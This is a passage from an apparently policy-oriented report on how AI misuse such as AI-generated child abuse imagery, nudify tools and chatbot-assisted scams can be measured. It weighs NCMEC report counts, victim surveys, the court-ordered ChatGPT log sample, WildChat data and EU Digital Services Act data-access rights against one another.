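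Both sides have a point. If the form had included a box for "found in training data", nobody would have mistaken Amazon's reports for reports of AI-made images. But the 12,000 training-data reports from other companies show that a company could already identify the source without one. A checkbox also wouldn't have revealed the false alarms. Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, so it's surprising that the explanation first came out through journalists.

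Amazon at first told Bloomberg that it didn't have the data to make its reports actionable. After Grassley's inquiry, it began having people check matches before reporting them, and its reports now include the file and its web address. As a result, the number of reports it files could fall from 1.1 million to a few thousand, even if the amount of abuse material online stays the same.

NCMEC's revised page gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000" and no longer mentions Amazon. The new figure is better, but someone who finds 1.5 million in an older article could conclude that reports fell by almost three quarters.

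Claims of rapid growth have already reappeared with the new total. In November 2026 Childlight, a child safety research institute, calculated that AI-related reports had risen by more than 8,400% since 2023. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) put the percentage in its headline. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) was more careful, explaining that the number of reports isn't the number of victims or images, and that AI's role is unknown in more than 200,000 of the reports. It also reported Childlight's own warning that reporting practices can make it look as if there has been a surge. Childlight recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children and mixtures of the two.

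### Why a count of reports can rise

The number of reports depends on how much abuse there is, but also on who reports, how hard they look and which box they tick on the report form. A change in the law can also have a large effect. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the rise to the REPORT Act of 2024, which made such reports compulsory, so the figures don't show that trafficking became twelve times as common.

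Amazon filed more reports because it looked harder. Pfefferkorn calculates that its AI division went from 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025.

Companies' labels can also make the count too low. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated, but companies had marked just over 11,000. These missing labels don't cancel out Amazon's error of ticking the box for about a million files that had nothing to do with AI-generated abuse, because the two errors concern different files and change from year to year.

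The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to get them removed, counts images instead of reports. It identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The 40% in the headline compares six months with twelve, and the monthly rate rose 2.8-fold. The IWF's number is much clearer than NCMEC's about what is being counted, but it still depends on how many people search and where.

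### Incident databases built from news stories

Some organisations count AI incidents by collecting news coverage, as the OECD's monitor did with Grok. Their counts depend on journalists much as the CyberTipline depends on companies. Reporters look harder for a kind of misuse after a scandal and are more likely to cover the first deepfake case at a school than the hundredth. An editor or a program then has to decide whether a story is about an AI incident and whether two stories are about the same one.

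The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much misuse there is. The OECD's monitor has at least two entries about Grok's sexualised images, one of which covers about three million images. A story about one fake nude of one pupil could also be a single entry, and it would add just as much to the total.

Databases can also preserve errors from news stories. An entry based on the July 2025 New York Times story would have recorded a flood of AI-generated images, and might still do so if nobody had revised it.

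Incident databases are more useful for finding cases to study, or for showing that a certain kind of misuse has happened, than for measuring trends. A researcher looking for trends could at least divide the number of entries by the number of news stories about AI. If both doubled, the rise in entries would be weak evidence of more misuse. But the ratio would still be misleading if journalists had become more interested in AI's harms.

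### Asking possible victims

Surveys avoid many of these problems because researchers can ask people about their experiences without needing company data. They can also pick up images made with open-weight models, which no company logs, and cases that nobody reported. Unreported cases are probably very numerous, since the CyberTipline received only about 5,700 reports directly from victims in 2025.

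UNICEF USA's *How Digital Technologies Enable Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that an estimated 20 million children aged 12 to 17, almost one in five, experienced sexual exploitation or abuse involving technology in a single year. Those figures imply a population of a little over 100 million children, so the estimate must cover only some countries. It also includes abuse that didn't involve AI, so it doesn't measure AI misuse.

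The Save the Children survey in Spain is closer to the subject than UNICEF's. One in five young people said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude when they were minors. The two surveys' fractions are similar but not comparable, because the Spanish one covers a single kind of abuse at any time before adulthood, while UNICEF's covers many kinds within one year.

Wording can change such results a lot. Someone might answer yes to "Has anyone targeted you with a fake nude?" because a classmate threatened to make one, but no to "Has anyone shared a fake nude of you?" Questions that specify AI can also be hard to answer, because victims may know that a picture is fake but not how it was made.

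A 20-year-old may also remember something that happened at 18 as having happened at 17, which would wrongly add a case to a survey about childhood. Others may have forgotten an incident or be too ashamed to mention it, even anonymously.

The hardest error to correct is that victims can't report images they don't know about. If half of all victims never find out, even a perfectly worded survey will miss half of them.

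Careless answers push the estimate up instead, and matter most when the abuse is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 respondents are victims and all of them say so, but 2% of the other 990 tick the wrong answer. The survey would find about 30 victims, about three times the true number. Amazon's scanner had the same problem, and a larger sample wouldn't solve it. A few careless answers would make little difference to a result as high as one in five.

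How respondents were chosen matters more for a result that high. A random sample of 1,000 people would give a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If people could choose to take part after seeing what the survey was about, victims might be much more or much less likely to answer than others, and the usual margin of error would not account for that.

Services that help victims remove images provide another count. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* says that hundreds of British under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves described them as faked or manipulated. NCMEC's removal service, Take It Down, received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, though these include real photos as well as fakes. Both counts leave out victims who don't know about the image or the service, and a publicity campaign could raise both counts even if the amount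 of abuse stayed the same.

Asking the same question of a new random sample every year would track the trend better. Each year's estimate might still be wrong, but if the errors stayed about the same, a large rise or fall would probably be real.

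## Chat logs outside the company: the court-ordered ChatGPT sample and volunteered chats

Chat logs contain users' actual requests, whereas surveys depend on what victims know and reports to the authorities depend on what companies look for. In a copyright case, a court made OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Some chatbot users have also let researchers publish their conversations.

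Researchers could measure misuse far better with the court-ordered sample than with the volunteered chats, which may come from people quite unlike ordinary users. But the people who can read the court-ordered sample are looking for copied news articles, and the chats that other researchers can download are the volunteered ones.

### How news publishers obtained 20 million chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for using Times articles without permission. Other publishers, including the Daily News and The Intercept, brought similar cases. A federal court in Manhattan is handling them together with lawsuits from book authors. The publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles for users, so in May 2024 they asked for chat logs related to their content.

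OpenAI compresses old chats before storing them. In an objection filed in the case, OpenAI (2025) said it couldn't find every chat that mentions the New York Times without first decompressing billions of them, so the two sides agreed to use a sample. In May 2025 the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion chats. OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, then accepted 20 million but kept the right to ask for more. In August they sent OpenAI a list of the chats they wanted, which they had chosen using metadata (details such as each chat's date, but not its text).

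In October the two sides disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI wanted to search the 20 million chats for the publishers' content and produce only the matches. The publishers estimated that these would be 0.001% to 0.006% of the total, or 200 to 1,200 chats. OpenAI argued that the rest were private and irrelevant. The publishers wanted all 20 million, and in a letter to the court they dismissed the privacy concern as "simply a pretext" (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

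Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the publishers on 7 November 2025. According to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, she considered even chats without copied articles relevant to OpenAI's defence of "fair use", which allows some copying without permission. That defence depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original articles. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she refused to reconsider in December. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

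The blog also points out that if one side controls the search, the other can't check that the results are complete. With only OpenAI's matches, the publishers could have estimated the search's precision but not its recall. Anyone measuring misuse from such matches would have the same problem.

### What OpenAI has handed over since

OpenAI first produced the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, according to a motion by News Plaintiffs (2026). Wang said this came to over a thousand per chat and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

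In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million chats from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, called these chats "recently discovered" and reported that the two sides would discuss privacy safeguards in a confidential meeting. The chats are evidently the sets of 78 million and 10 million described in the publishers' motion. OpenAI had already de-identified both sets. In May, OpenAI told the publishers that they had been able to inspect the larger set since April 2025. The publishers replied in their motion that this "makes no sense", since OpenAI had spent months fighting its release.

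The publishers filed that motion in July, asking the court to penalise OpenAI. They accuse the company of hiding its ability to search its logs and of deleting chats after the court had ordered it to keep them. Among other penalties, they want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026)). In August OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026)).

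OpenAI's timeline, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, runs to 30 October 2026 and lists no ruling on the penalties. The publishers were also still waiting to learn whether the judge would decide the case without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### Who can read the sample

OpenAI had to give the 20 million chats to both the news publishers and the authors, whose experts can analyse them for the case, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). A protective order governs how they may use the evidence. OpenAI says its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant.

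So an expert who noticed thousands of scam letters in the sample couldn't simply publish a paper about them. Results can become public through a trial or court filings, but the parties black out confidential passages in the filings. In the public version of the publishers' July motion, even OpenAI's figure for the share of all chats it had deleted is blacked out.

At least one similar sample exists. In a lawsuit by music publishers, a California court ordered Anthropic to produce five million records of prompts and answers. OpenAI stresses that Anthropic had offered to hand over its whole sample, so that court never had to weigh users' privacy in the same way.

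### What 20 million chats could measure

The sample was drawn at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024 and leaves out business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Its 20 million chats are at most 0.1% of OpenAI's logs, which number in the tens of billions. The 0.5% reported in National Law Review would mean OpenAI had only four billion.

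A small share is no obstacle to measuring misuse, because the precision of an estimate depends on how many cases the sample contains. As with visitors in Similarweb's panel, the 95% range either way is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of cases. If one chat in 10,000 is misuse, the results would be:

| Chats in the sample | Expected cases | 95% range either way |
|---|---|---|
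| 20 million | 2,000 | 4% |
| 5 million | 500 | 9% |
| 200,000 | 20 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 2 | Too few cases for the formula |

A researcher who found two cases in 20,000 chats could conclude only that the rate was probably between one in 83,000 and one in 2,800. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a sample of that size would have a 14% chance of containing no cases. A sample of 20,000 Grok images was large enough for CCDH because it classed about two thirds of them as sexualised.

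Unlike an audit with research accounts, a sample with 2,000 cases would also show how often ChatGPT had fulfilled real users' requests, to within about two percentage points. Tracking misuse over time would be harder. If the cases were spread evenly over the 24 months, each month would have about 83, with a margin of error of about 21%. That is precise enough to detect a doubling but not a 10% rise.

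The sample would be much less useful for counting misusers. At a sampling rate of 0.1%, someone with 1,000 chats would appear about once, so a person who runs scams all day could look the same as someone who tried one on a single afternoon.

### Finding 2,000 cases among 20 million

A researcher would need a classifier to find cases of misuse. Suppose it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one harmless chat in 1,000. It would flag 1,800 real cases and about 20,000 harmless chats. A team could read all the flagged chats and discard the false alarms.

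The 200 missed cases are a bigger problem. They would be scattered among almost 20 million unflagged chats, so someone would have to read about 100,000 chats to find one. Without that work, the researcher couldn't tell whether the classifier had missed 10% of the misuse or half of it. Either error is larger than the 4% sampling range. It would take less reading to run a second, looser classifier and read mostly the chats it flags, but this would miss any misuse that neither classifier flags.

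### The chats that are missing

The publishers allege that more than a million of the chats they had selected, about 5% of the sample, were gone when OpenAI went to produce them. OpenAI substituted other chats and also replaced 731,402 chats because of what it called a processing error.

If users had deleted those million chats themselves, they may have had a reason. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the surviving chats is misuse but that the rate among the deleted ones was ten times higher. The rate in the original selection would then be

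$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 10 = 1.45 \text{ per } 10{,}000$$

The true rate would be 45% higher than the sample suggests, a difference ten times the sampling error.

That calculation covers only chats that disappeared after the publishers chose them. Users can also delete a chat soon after writing it or use ChatGPT's "Temporary Chat" feature, which a cautious fraudster might well prefer. The publishers say that OpenAI has destroyed billions of such chats, along with nearly all its API logs. If so, even a court could no longer obtain a sample of how people used OpenAI's models through other companies' apps in those years, including any nudify apps that used them.

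The publishers also claim that the substitutions left too few chats where ChatGPT had fetched material from the web. This matters more for copyright than for fraud, but it's another reason not to treat the sample as perfectly random. The extra 88 million chats wouldn't solve these problems. OpenAI has called such collections "non-representative", and outsiders don't know how it chose the chats.

### Chats that users agreed to publish

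The best-known public collection is WildChat. Zhao and colleagues (2024) collected its over one million conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree to share their data. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), one notice they accepted read, "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared".

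Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers that detect toxic text, such as sexual or abusive material. One, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of users' messages, and the other, from OpenAI, flagged 6.05%. The share of messages counted as toxic is 3.73% if both classifiers have to flag a message and 10.4% if either one is enough.

Neither figure measures the rate of misuse. Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, so all other kinds of toxic content made up 0.7% of all messages. Much of the sexual material could be fiction that harms nobody. But a romance scammer's polite letter contains nothing toxic, so both classifiers would probably miss it.

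An earlier study, *ToxicChat* (2023), relied on human readers. Four researchers labelled a random sample of exchanges with an online demonstration of Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, from two weeks in spring 2023. They counted a message as toxic if at least three of them agreed that it was, which gave a rate of 7.22%. Their agreement was 96%. If that is an average over pairs of researchers, the kappa score would be about 0.71, close to the scores in the Delft study of Grok.

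A later release, WildChat-4.8M, has a higher toxicity rate, but it is a share of conversations, whereas the first study counted messages. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the publishers of the data removed 1.54 million toxic conversations from the full collection, leaving 3.20 million, so they had classed 32% of the conversations as toxic. Counting conversations instead of messages could account for a rate this high. If one toxic message makes a whole conversation toxic and each message independently has a 10% chance of being flagged, 34% of four-message conversations would be toxic.

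The later collection is also very repetitive. After removing exact duplicates, the 2026 researchers had about a million English conversations that weren't in the first release. A filter for repeated wording removed 76% of them. A few people or automated programs could therefore strongly affect any rate calculated from the collection. These figures come from the cleaned version, so they don't show whether the toxic conversations were just as repetitive.

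Anyone who searches the cleaned version of WildChat, which has 3.20 million conversations, will find much less misuse than users attempted, because the toxic conversations have been removed.

### Why volunteers give a skewed rate

People's reasons for choosing WildChat may be related to misuse. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that a free service with no login may have attracted people with less money, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. It also cites a comparison with a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, which found that heavy users were especially dominant in WildChat. But the notice about publication may have put off people planning a crime.

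This is self-selection, and its effect on a rare kind of misuse is roughly

$$\text{observed rate} \approx \text{true rate} \times \frac{\text{chance that a misuse chat enters the collection}}{\text{chance that any other chat enters it}}$$

Suppose one chat in 1,000 is misuse. If misuse chats are five times as likely as others to end up in a collection, the observed rate will be about five in 1,000. If they are only a tenth as likely, it will be about one in 10,000. The observed rates in the two collections would differ by a factor of about 50 even if the chats came from the same population of users. Collecting more chats in the same way would reduce the random error in each rate but not the bias.

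Shared chats have a different bias. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal information in chats, compares WildChat with ShareGPT, a set of conversations that people chose to share. Someone might post a funny poem or a trick that got a chatbot to swear, but a blackmailer has no reason to post a draft threat. Researchers can therefore use such a collection to find jailbreaks that people are proud of, but not to measure how common fraud is.

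A third method is data donation, in which people download their own chat history and give it to researchers. Unlike with shared links, researchers can invite a random sample of people and see how many refuse, and they get each donor's whole history instead of the few chats that person chose to share. But donors can delete embarrassing conversations first, and fraudsters can decline. If one user in 1,000 had used a chatbot for fraud, 2,000 donors would include about two such people, even if they were as willing to donate as everyone else. Donation is more promising for studying common behaviour, such as asking for medical advice, than for studying serious crime.

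Researchers can still use volunteered chats to learn how people phrase harmful requests, to see how models respond to real users, and to test classifiers on real prompts instead of invented ones. Auditors could also use them to write more realistic tests, as long as they don't assume that WildChat contains the same mix of requests that ChatGPT receives.

### What de-identification leaves behind

De-identification removes or masks details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, but the remaining details can still identify someone. If a chat mentions the only dentist in a small town, her divorce and her son's rare illness, a neighbour would recognise her even without her name.

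OpenAI made this argument in court by citing the Times's own reporting. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them.

Linking several chats by the same person increases the risk of identifying them, because each chat may add another detail. WildChat includes each user's country and a scrambled version of their internet address, which lets researchers group conversations. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, also linked chats from different addresses when the researchers suspected that one person had written them. The study did not try to identify anyone, but someone else could try. The court-ordered sample offers fewer chances to link chats because most users will appear only a few times, but a single long conversation can reveal enough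 to identify someone.

Stronger redaction protects people better but makes the data less useful. The first version of the court-ordered sample was an extreme case, but even removing names carefully makes some misuse harder to recognise. If a user asks for a threatening letter to "[NAME]", a researcher may not be able to tell whether the target is a former partner or a character in a novel.

Judges Wang and Stein accepted that users had a privacy interest in their chats. They relied on the combination of a limited sample (20 million chats instead of tens of billions), de-identification, and the protective order. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. The protective order is the main difference from AOL's data release, which anyone could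 search.

OpenAI had cited a case in which an appeals court refused to give regulators thousands of wiretapped phone calls until the irrelevant ones were removed. Stein replied that ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted" their messages to OpenAI, unlike people whose calls the government had secretly recorded. That distinction is fair for the users, but it doesn't apply to a woman whose ex-partner pastes her messages into ChatGPT. In a study of harassment or fake nudes, sharing the logs may harm people like her the most.

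OpenAI also cited a 2021 case about the weight-loss app Noom, in which the judge ordered a search for relevant chats before Noom handed any over. OpenAI argued that its own case involved "8,000 times more private conversations." But it evidently got that number by dividing 20 million ChatGPT conversations by 2,500 Noom users, each of whom could have had many chats.

WildChat also raises a privacy problem, because its users could agree to publish their own words but not to expose the people they wrote about. Its creators mask personal details that software detects and remove chats when users ask. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* respects those removals by releasing only labels and ID numbers, which other researchers have to match with the current official collection. But anyone who downloaded an older copy still has the deleted chats. OpenAI could avoid that risk by letting researchers analyse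 logs on computers it controls, without giving them a copy.

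## EU data-access rights: the requests to X

The news publishers got ChatGPT logs by suing OpenAI. In the European Union, researchers can ask the largest online services for data without going to court, under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The article gives them a right to data that anyone can see on a service and a separate right to data that only the company holds. Both rights cover only services that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

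### Who can ask for what

Paragraph 12 of the article covers public data, such as posts on X. The researcher applies to the company, which has to decide "without undue delay". Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, such as records of how many people saw a post. The researcher applies to a national regulator instead. If the regulator approves the researcher and the project, it sends the company a request that the company has to fulfil. Researchers approved this way are called vetted researchers.

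| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraph 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Researchers at a university or other research organisation |
| Purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU | The same, and assessing what the company does about those risks |
| What they must show | Independence from commercial interests, who funds the work, secure data handling and a need for the data | The same, plus a commitment to publish the results free of charge |
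| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| Time allowed | "Without undue delay" | A "reasonable period" that the regulator sets |

The DSA's systemic risks include illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors, so a study of fake nudes of European schoolgirls should qualify easily. A study of American victims wouldn't qualify, because the risks have to be in the EU.

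Applicants have more difficulty showing that they need the data when misuse is rare. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that the data must be limited in scope, and necessary and proportionate to the research. But estimating the rate of misuse requires a random sample. If one item in 10,000 is misuse, a sample with 100 cases also contains about a million harmless items, and the applicant has to persuade the regulator that those are necessary too.

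The company can object to a regulator's request within 15 days if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the regulator then has another 15 days to decide.

The detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect only on 29 October 2025, according to *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*, a notice from Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission. By early September 2026, AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, take readers away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) mention the project in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. At least one application therefore succeeded within about ten months, but one case doesn't show how long most applicants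 wait.

Much depends on the Irish regulator, which is responsible for 17 of the 28 designated services on the European Commission's list, last updated on 6 November 2026. The 17 include X, ChatGPT, Apple's App Store and all of the Google and Meta services on the list.

### AlgorithmWatch's request to X

AlgorithmWatch was building a system to detect nudify tools on large platforms, partly from examples the public sent in. In June 2025 it asked X for public data under paragraph 12. Marsh reports that X refused, saying the application "fails to demonstrate" a link to the systemic risks in the DSA. AlgorithmWatch complained through X's online form in July and later emailed individual employees, but nobody answered.

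The DSA Data Access Collaboratory, a research project that tracks how platforms handle these requests, found that X had rejected many others with identical text. Marsh concludes that the text is probably a default refusal. X's reason could in principle be valid, since an application on a suitable subject can still be badly argued, but a default refusal seems more likely than many unrelated applicants all making the same mistake.

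This finding isn't a rejection rate, and the cases the Collaboratory hears about may be unusual, since applicants who got the data without trouble have less reason to tell anyone. X could show whether these cases are typical by publishing how many applications it received, how many it approved and how long each took.

Even without the data, AlgorithmWatch found X accounts that offered to undress people in photos, ranked nudify tools or ran competitions for free credits. Many had hundreds of followers and names containing words like "Nudify". When AlgorithmWatch reported a post about wanting to see a neighbour without clothes, X replied that the post didn't violate its policies. AlgorithmWatch couldn't count such accounts without the systematic search of X that it had asked to do.

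Apple and Google, by contrast, gave AlgorithmWatch data on their app stores fairly readily. Meta offers access through an official tool, but researchers must first accept rules that Marsh calls burdensome. Some of these rules make it difficult to report violating content, which is a drawback for a project meant to find and flag nudify tools.

Unequal access also distorts comparisons between platforms. If researchers can count nudify tools only where the company cooperates, the published counts will omit X, however many such tools its users promote.

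### The fine and X's plan

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Two of the three breaches were misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate advert archive (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The third was X's failure to give researchers public data. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission found that researchers could no longer collect X's data independently and that X's application procedure was full of obstacles.

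In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems. X agreed to screen applicants better, process applications much faster and give approved researchers free access to public data through its API, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. X has six months to make these changes, and an independent audit will follow (The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026)). The deadline therefore falls in mid-January 2027, about 19 months after AlgorithmWatch sent its request.

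The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). The Commission approved it anyway and promised to monitor X closely.

Processing time is a poor test of whether access has improved, because X could shorten it by refusing applications faster. The auditor would also need the share of applications that X approved, its reasons for refusing others, and some check on whether approved researchers could draw the samples they needed.

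X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, and the Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). If X wins, the Commission may find it harder to hold the company to the plan.

### The Grok investigation

The Commission opened a separate investigation of X on 26 January 2026, after the flood of sexualised images. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

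Very large platforms have to assess their own systemic risks every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports so far mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread on X as a low risk. The reports treated the protection of minors mostly as checking ages and controlling children's access, which leaves out children whose photos other people misuse.

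The investigation was still undecided in early December 2026, and the Commission's list records no further step on Grok since January. That isn't unusually slow. The same list gives the dates of the three cases that have ended in fines:

| Company | Investigation opened | Fine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 May 2026 | 19 months |
| X (checkmarks, adverts, research data) | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | Almost 24 months |
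| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 20 July 2026 | 28 months |

At the same pace, a fine over Grok would come between August 2027 and May 2028. Three cases are too few for a reliable forecast, and the Commission may not fine X at all. But most of the images date from a few weeks around New Year, so if researchers wait for the outcome before asking for data, users and X will have deleted much of it.

### Do these rights cover chatbots?

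ChatGPT is the only chatbot on the European Commission's list. The Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers will then be able to request data from OpenAI under Article 40.

The label "search engine" may limit what researchers can request. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can answer users by searching the web (Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). But someone who asks ChatGPT for a fake love letter may get one without any search. OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million monthly EU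 users covers only the search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that these users are only part of ChatGPT's audience.

They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated as a social network but not as a messaging service. If the Commission treated ChatGPT the same way, ordinary chats would fall outside the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine think chats could still be included, because OpenAI also has to assess risks from "related systems", and the chat function could be one. In early November the Commission had still not published its decision on ChatGPT, so outsiders couldn't check which parts of the service it covered.

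Even if the designation covers chats, the right to public data is of little use for measuring misuse of ChatGPT. Unlike @Grok, ChatGPT shows its answers only to the person who asked, unless that person shares them.

The right to non-public data is more promising. Paragraph 4 does not limit it to posts or other published material, but whether it covers people's private chats is unsettled. OpenAI could object that a request would expose confidential information, and the regulator would have to decide whether reading strangers' conversations was proportionate.

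A vetted researcher might have a better chance by asking for numbers instead of text. OpenAI could supply the number of EU conversations each month, the number its classifiers flagged for fraud, and the results of its checks on random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations. The researcher could then correct for the classifiers' mistakes and estimate how common fraud is without seeing any chats. The estimate would still depend on OpenAI's definition of fraud and on its staff's labels.

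Other AI tools come under the DSA if they are part of a service that the Commission has already designated, as AI Overviews are part of Google Search. The Commission said in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the act this way, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*.

X is on the list, but Grok isn't listed separately. Vergnolle identifies three variants of Grok and argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees and includes the separate app and website, vetted researchers would have a much stronger case for requesting data about private use of Grok, which none of the public counts could measure. If the Commission includes only the @Grok account, researchers might get better data on the part of Grok that outsiders can already see.

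The rights don't cover most nudify websites. The busiest one ISD found had about nine million visitors a month worldwide, far below the EU threshold of 45 million. Telegram, where many nudify bots operate, isn't covered either. Researchers can use Article 40 to study how people find these tools through app stores, search engines and adverts, but not to find out what users do with them.

### The lawsuit against CCDH

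Researchers who can't get permission sometimes collect the data anyway. In July 2023 X sued one group, CCDH, over reports that hate speech had increased on the platform under Musk. X accused CCDH of breaching its terms of service by scraping, which means collecting posts automatically. It also claimed that CCDH had used another organisation's login to get X data from Brandwatch, the commercial tool that ISD later used to count requests to Grok. X wanted compensation for advertising it had lost after the reports came out.

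Charles Breyer, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case in March 2024. He concluded that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech, and that X couldn't use a contract claim to recover losses caused by what CCDH had published. X appealed, and according to Conger and colleagues, the appeal was still pending in January 2026.

The dismissal doesn't give researchers a general right to scrape X. It depended largely on the kind of loss X claimed, so a company that sued over the cost of running its servers, or asked only for an order to stop, might do better. Even with the dismissal, CCDH still didn't have a final result two and a half years after X sued. A small non-profit might decide not to collect the data rather than risk such a long case, and a count of lawsuits would miss studies abandoned for this reason.

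A safe harbour like the one proposed for people who test chatbots would help here too. Article 40 offers some protection in the EU, since a researcher with approved access doesn't need to scrape. But under paragraph 12 the company makes the first decision on who gets approval, so X could refuse a researcher and then object when they collected the posts without permission.

### How prices and limits shape a sample

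X's official API is the safer way to collect posts, but the cost can rule out a good sample. Under X's 2023 prices, a customer could read 10,000 posts for $100 a month or a million for $5,000 a month. At the height of the craze, @Grok was posting about 20,000 images an hour. At that rate, the cheaper plan would have covered half an hour of posts and the more expensive one about two days.

CCDH needed to classify only 20,000 images, but it drew them at random from a collection of more than 4.6 million. At a million posts a month, building that collection would have taken nearly five months. A researcher who could read only 20,000 posts would have to choose them another way, such as taking the latest ones or searching for keywords, as CIR did when it ran into the API's limits. Either method could give a very different share of sexualised images.

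Fontana and colleagues collected @Grok's replies more cheaply by using ten research accounts to send automated requests to the same internal address that X's website uses to load them. They used several accounts because X would have been more likely to slow down or block a single one. They distinguish this from scraping because they requested the data directly instead of copying it from web pages, but X might not accept the distinction.

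Under X's terms from November 2024, anyone who accesses more than a million posts in 24 hours without permission owes $15,000 per million. The Delft team collected only about 160,000 posts a day, but X could still argue that any automated collection broke its rules.

The team also set its own limit of about 3,000 requests a day to avoid straining X. Each request returned around 20 conversations, so the team could collect at most about 60,000 a day, however busy Grok was. The number of cases it found therefore can't be used to track growth in abuse. If Grok's activity had doubled while the share of abusive conversations stayed the same, the team would have found about the same number of cases, even though the real number had doubled.

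## Ways to give independent parties access to usage data

Suppose an outside group wants to know what share of a chatbot's conversations are requests for help with romance scams. Access to the logs would not be enough to make its answer credible. Six conditions matter:

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The group publishes its definition before it sees any data | It can widen or narrow "scam" until the number suits it |
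| The group draws the sample itself | The company can leave out a bad month or a bad product |
| The company discloses the total number of conversations | Nobody can turn a count of cases into a rate |
| A second party checks the labels | One person or one AI model decides the result |
| The sample covers API traffic as well as the company's own app | Misuse through other companies' apps disappears |
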